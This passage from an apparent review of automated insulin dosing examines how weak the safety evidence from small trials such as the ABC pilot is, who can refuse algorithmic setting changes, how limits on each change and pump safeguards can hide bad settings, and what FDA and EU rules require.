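Colmegna and colleagues reported no severe lows in the ABC pilot and concluded that the system was safe to use with Control-IQ. But a rate of one severe low per patient every 18 months would also fit that result. If the usual rate were one per patient every ten years and the new settings doubled it, the pilot would still have had a 40% chance of seeing none. A trial would need about 235 patient-years in each of two groups to detect a doubling reliably.

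The calculation also assumes that everyone has the same risk, but severe lows tend to happen repeatedly to the same people. The main ABC trial sensibly excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year, so even a perfect result would provide little evidence about the people most at risk.

In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, 26 adults with type 2 diabetes on dialysis each spent 20 days on a closed-loop system and 20 on their usual treatment. There was one severe low during the closed-loop period and none during usual treatment. With about 17 patient-months in each period, the upper limits are 0.28 severe lows per patient-month for the closed loop and 0.18 for usual treatment. The trial therefore can't show which treatment is safer. The severe low happened while the closed loop was not operating,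 but it is still relevant because people using these devices at home will also have times when the automation is off.

Time below 70 mg/dL is more informative because it is measured in every participant every day. In the ABC pilot, the group with the information module spent an estimated 0.54 percentage points more time below range, or about 8 minutes a day. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 1 minute less to 17 minutes more. Colmegna and colleagues describe this as no increase, but the interval includes increases that some patients would care about.

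All these figures pool people together, so they can't replace the statistical safety test on one person's data.

### Who can stop a bad change

An automated system can adjust insulin doses on its own or suggest a change for someone to accept. The trials differ in how much chance a person had to refuse a change.

| System | Reinforcement learning | How it learns | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
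| ABC | No | From recent records, every two weeks | The user, before settings change |
| Neural-net artificial pancreas | No | By copying a controller | Nobody checks each dose |
| Learned bolus priming | Yes | Unclear | Nobody checks each dose |
| RL-DITR | Yes | On a model of patients | Hospital staff, presumably |
| ABBA | Yes | From the person's results during use | The user |
| McGill adviser | No | From the person's records, every week | The user, at each injection |

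Approval is practical for a change every week or two, but not for a dose every few minutes. If settings changed fortnightly, clinicians at a clinic with 1,000 patients would have 26,000 changes to review each year. At five minutes each, this would take about 2,200 hours, more than one full-time job. Letting patients approve the changes would save clinicians this time, but patients may be less able to recognise a dangerous setting.

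Designers can also limit the size of each change. This protects against a sudden mistake but not a gradual one. If an algorithm may lower CR by up to 10% every two weeks, eight changes could take it from 10 to 4.3 in 16 weeks. The dose for a 60 g meal would then rise from 6 units to 14. Designers could prevent this by also limiting how far the settings can move in total from those a clinician has approved.

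The pump also has a safeguard against low glucose. According to its maker, Tandem Diabetes Care, Control-IQ+ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and reduces or stops basal insulin if the predicted level is too low. It can also increase basal insulin and give automatic correction doses, so it depends on the sensor reading neither too high nor too low.

This protection can also hide a bad setting. Suppose a person needs 1 unit of basal insulin an hour, but a retuned pump is programmed to give 1.3. While the sensor works, the controller withholds the extra insulin and glucose looks normal. If the sensor then fails for six hours overnight and the pump returns to its programmed rate, the person gets 1.8 units too many. If each unit lowers glucose by 36 mg/dL, that could take it from 120 to about 55 mg/dL. The programmed settings therefore need to be safe without automatic corrections, and good results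 with the automation on don't prove that they are.

### What regulators require

The FDA classifies an "interoperable automated glycemic controller", software that works with compatible pumps and sensors, as a class II (moderate-risk) device with special requirements. Innolitics (2025) reproduces these requirements for a Tandem controller. The maker must show in a human factors study that the intended users can operate the device safely. The maker must also specify which sensors and pumps can connect to the device and how data transmission will be kept secure and reliable. Where the FDA considers it necessary, the maker must keep collecting data after the product goes on sale, to confirm that it is safe in ordinary use and to watch for rare harms. This partly makes up for short trials, because thousands of users can supply far more patient-years of data than a study of 72 people.

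US law also lets the FDA approve some future changes in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the company make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. For a dosing algorithm, the plan might cover retraining on new records and list the tests that the new version must pass. Such a plan would be harder to write for a policy that keeps changing by itself as it treats each patient, because nobody can test every version in advance.

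The European Union is stricter about closed-loop systems. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation lists them as an example of class III, the highest risk class, so an independent "notified body" must assess them before sale and approve later changes that could affect safety. A separate rule covers software that only advises on treatment, and sets its class by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. An insulin adviser could therefore also be placed in a high class, even though the patient makes the final decision.
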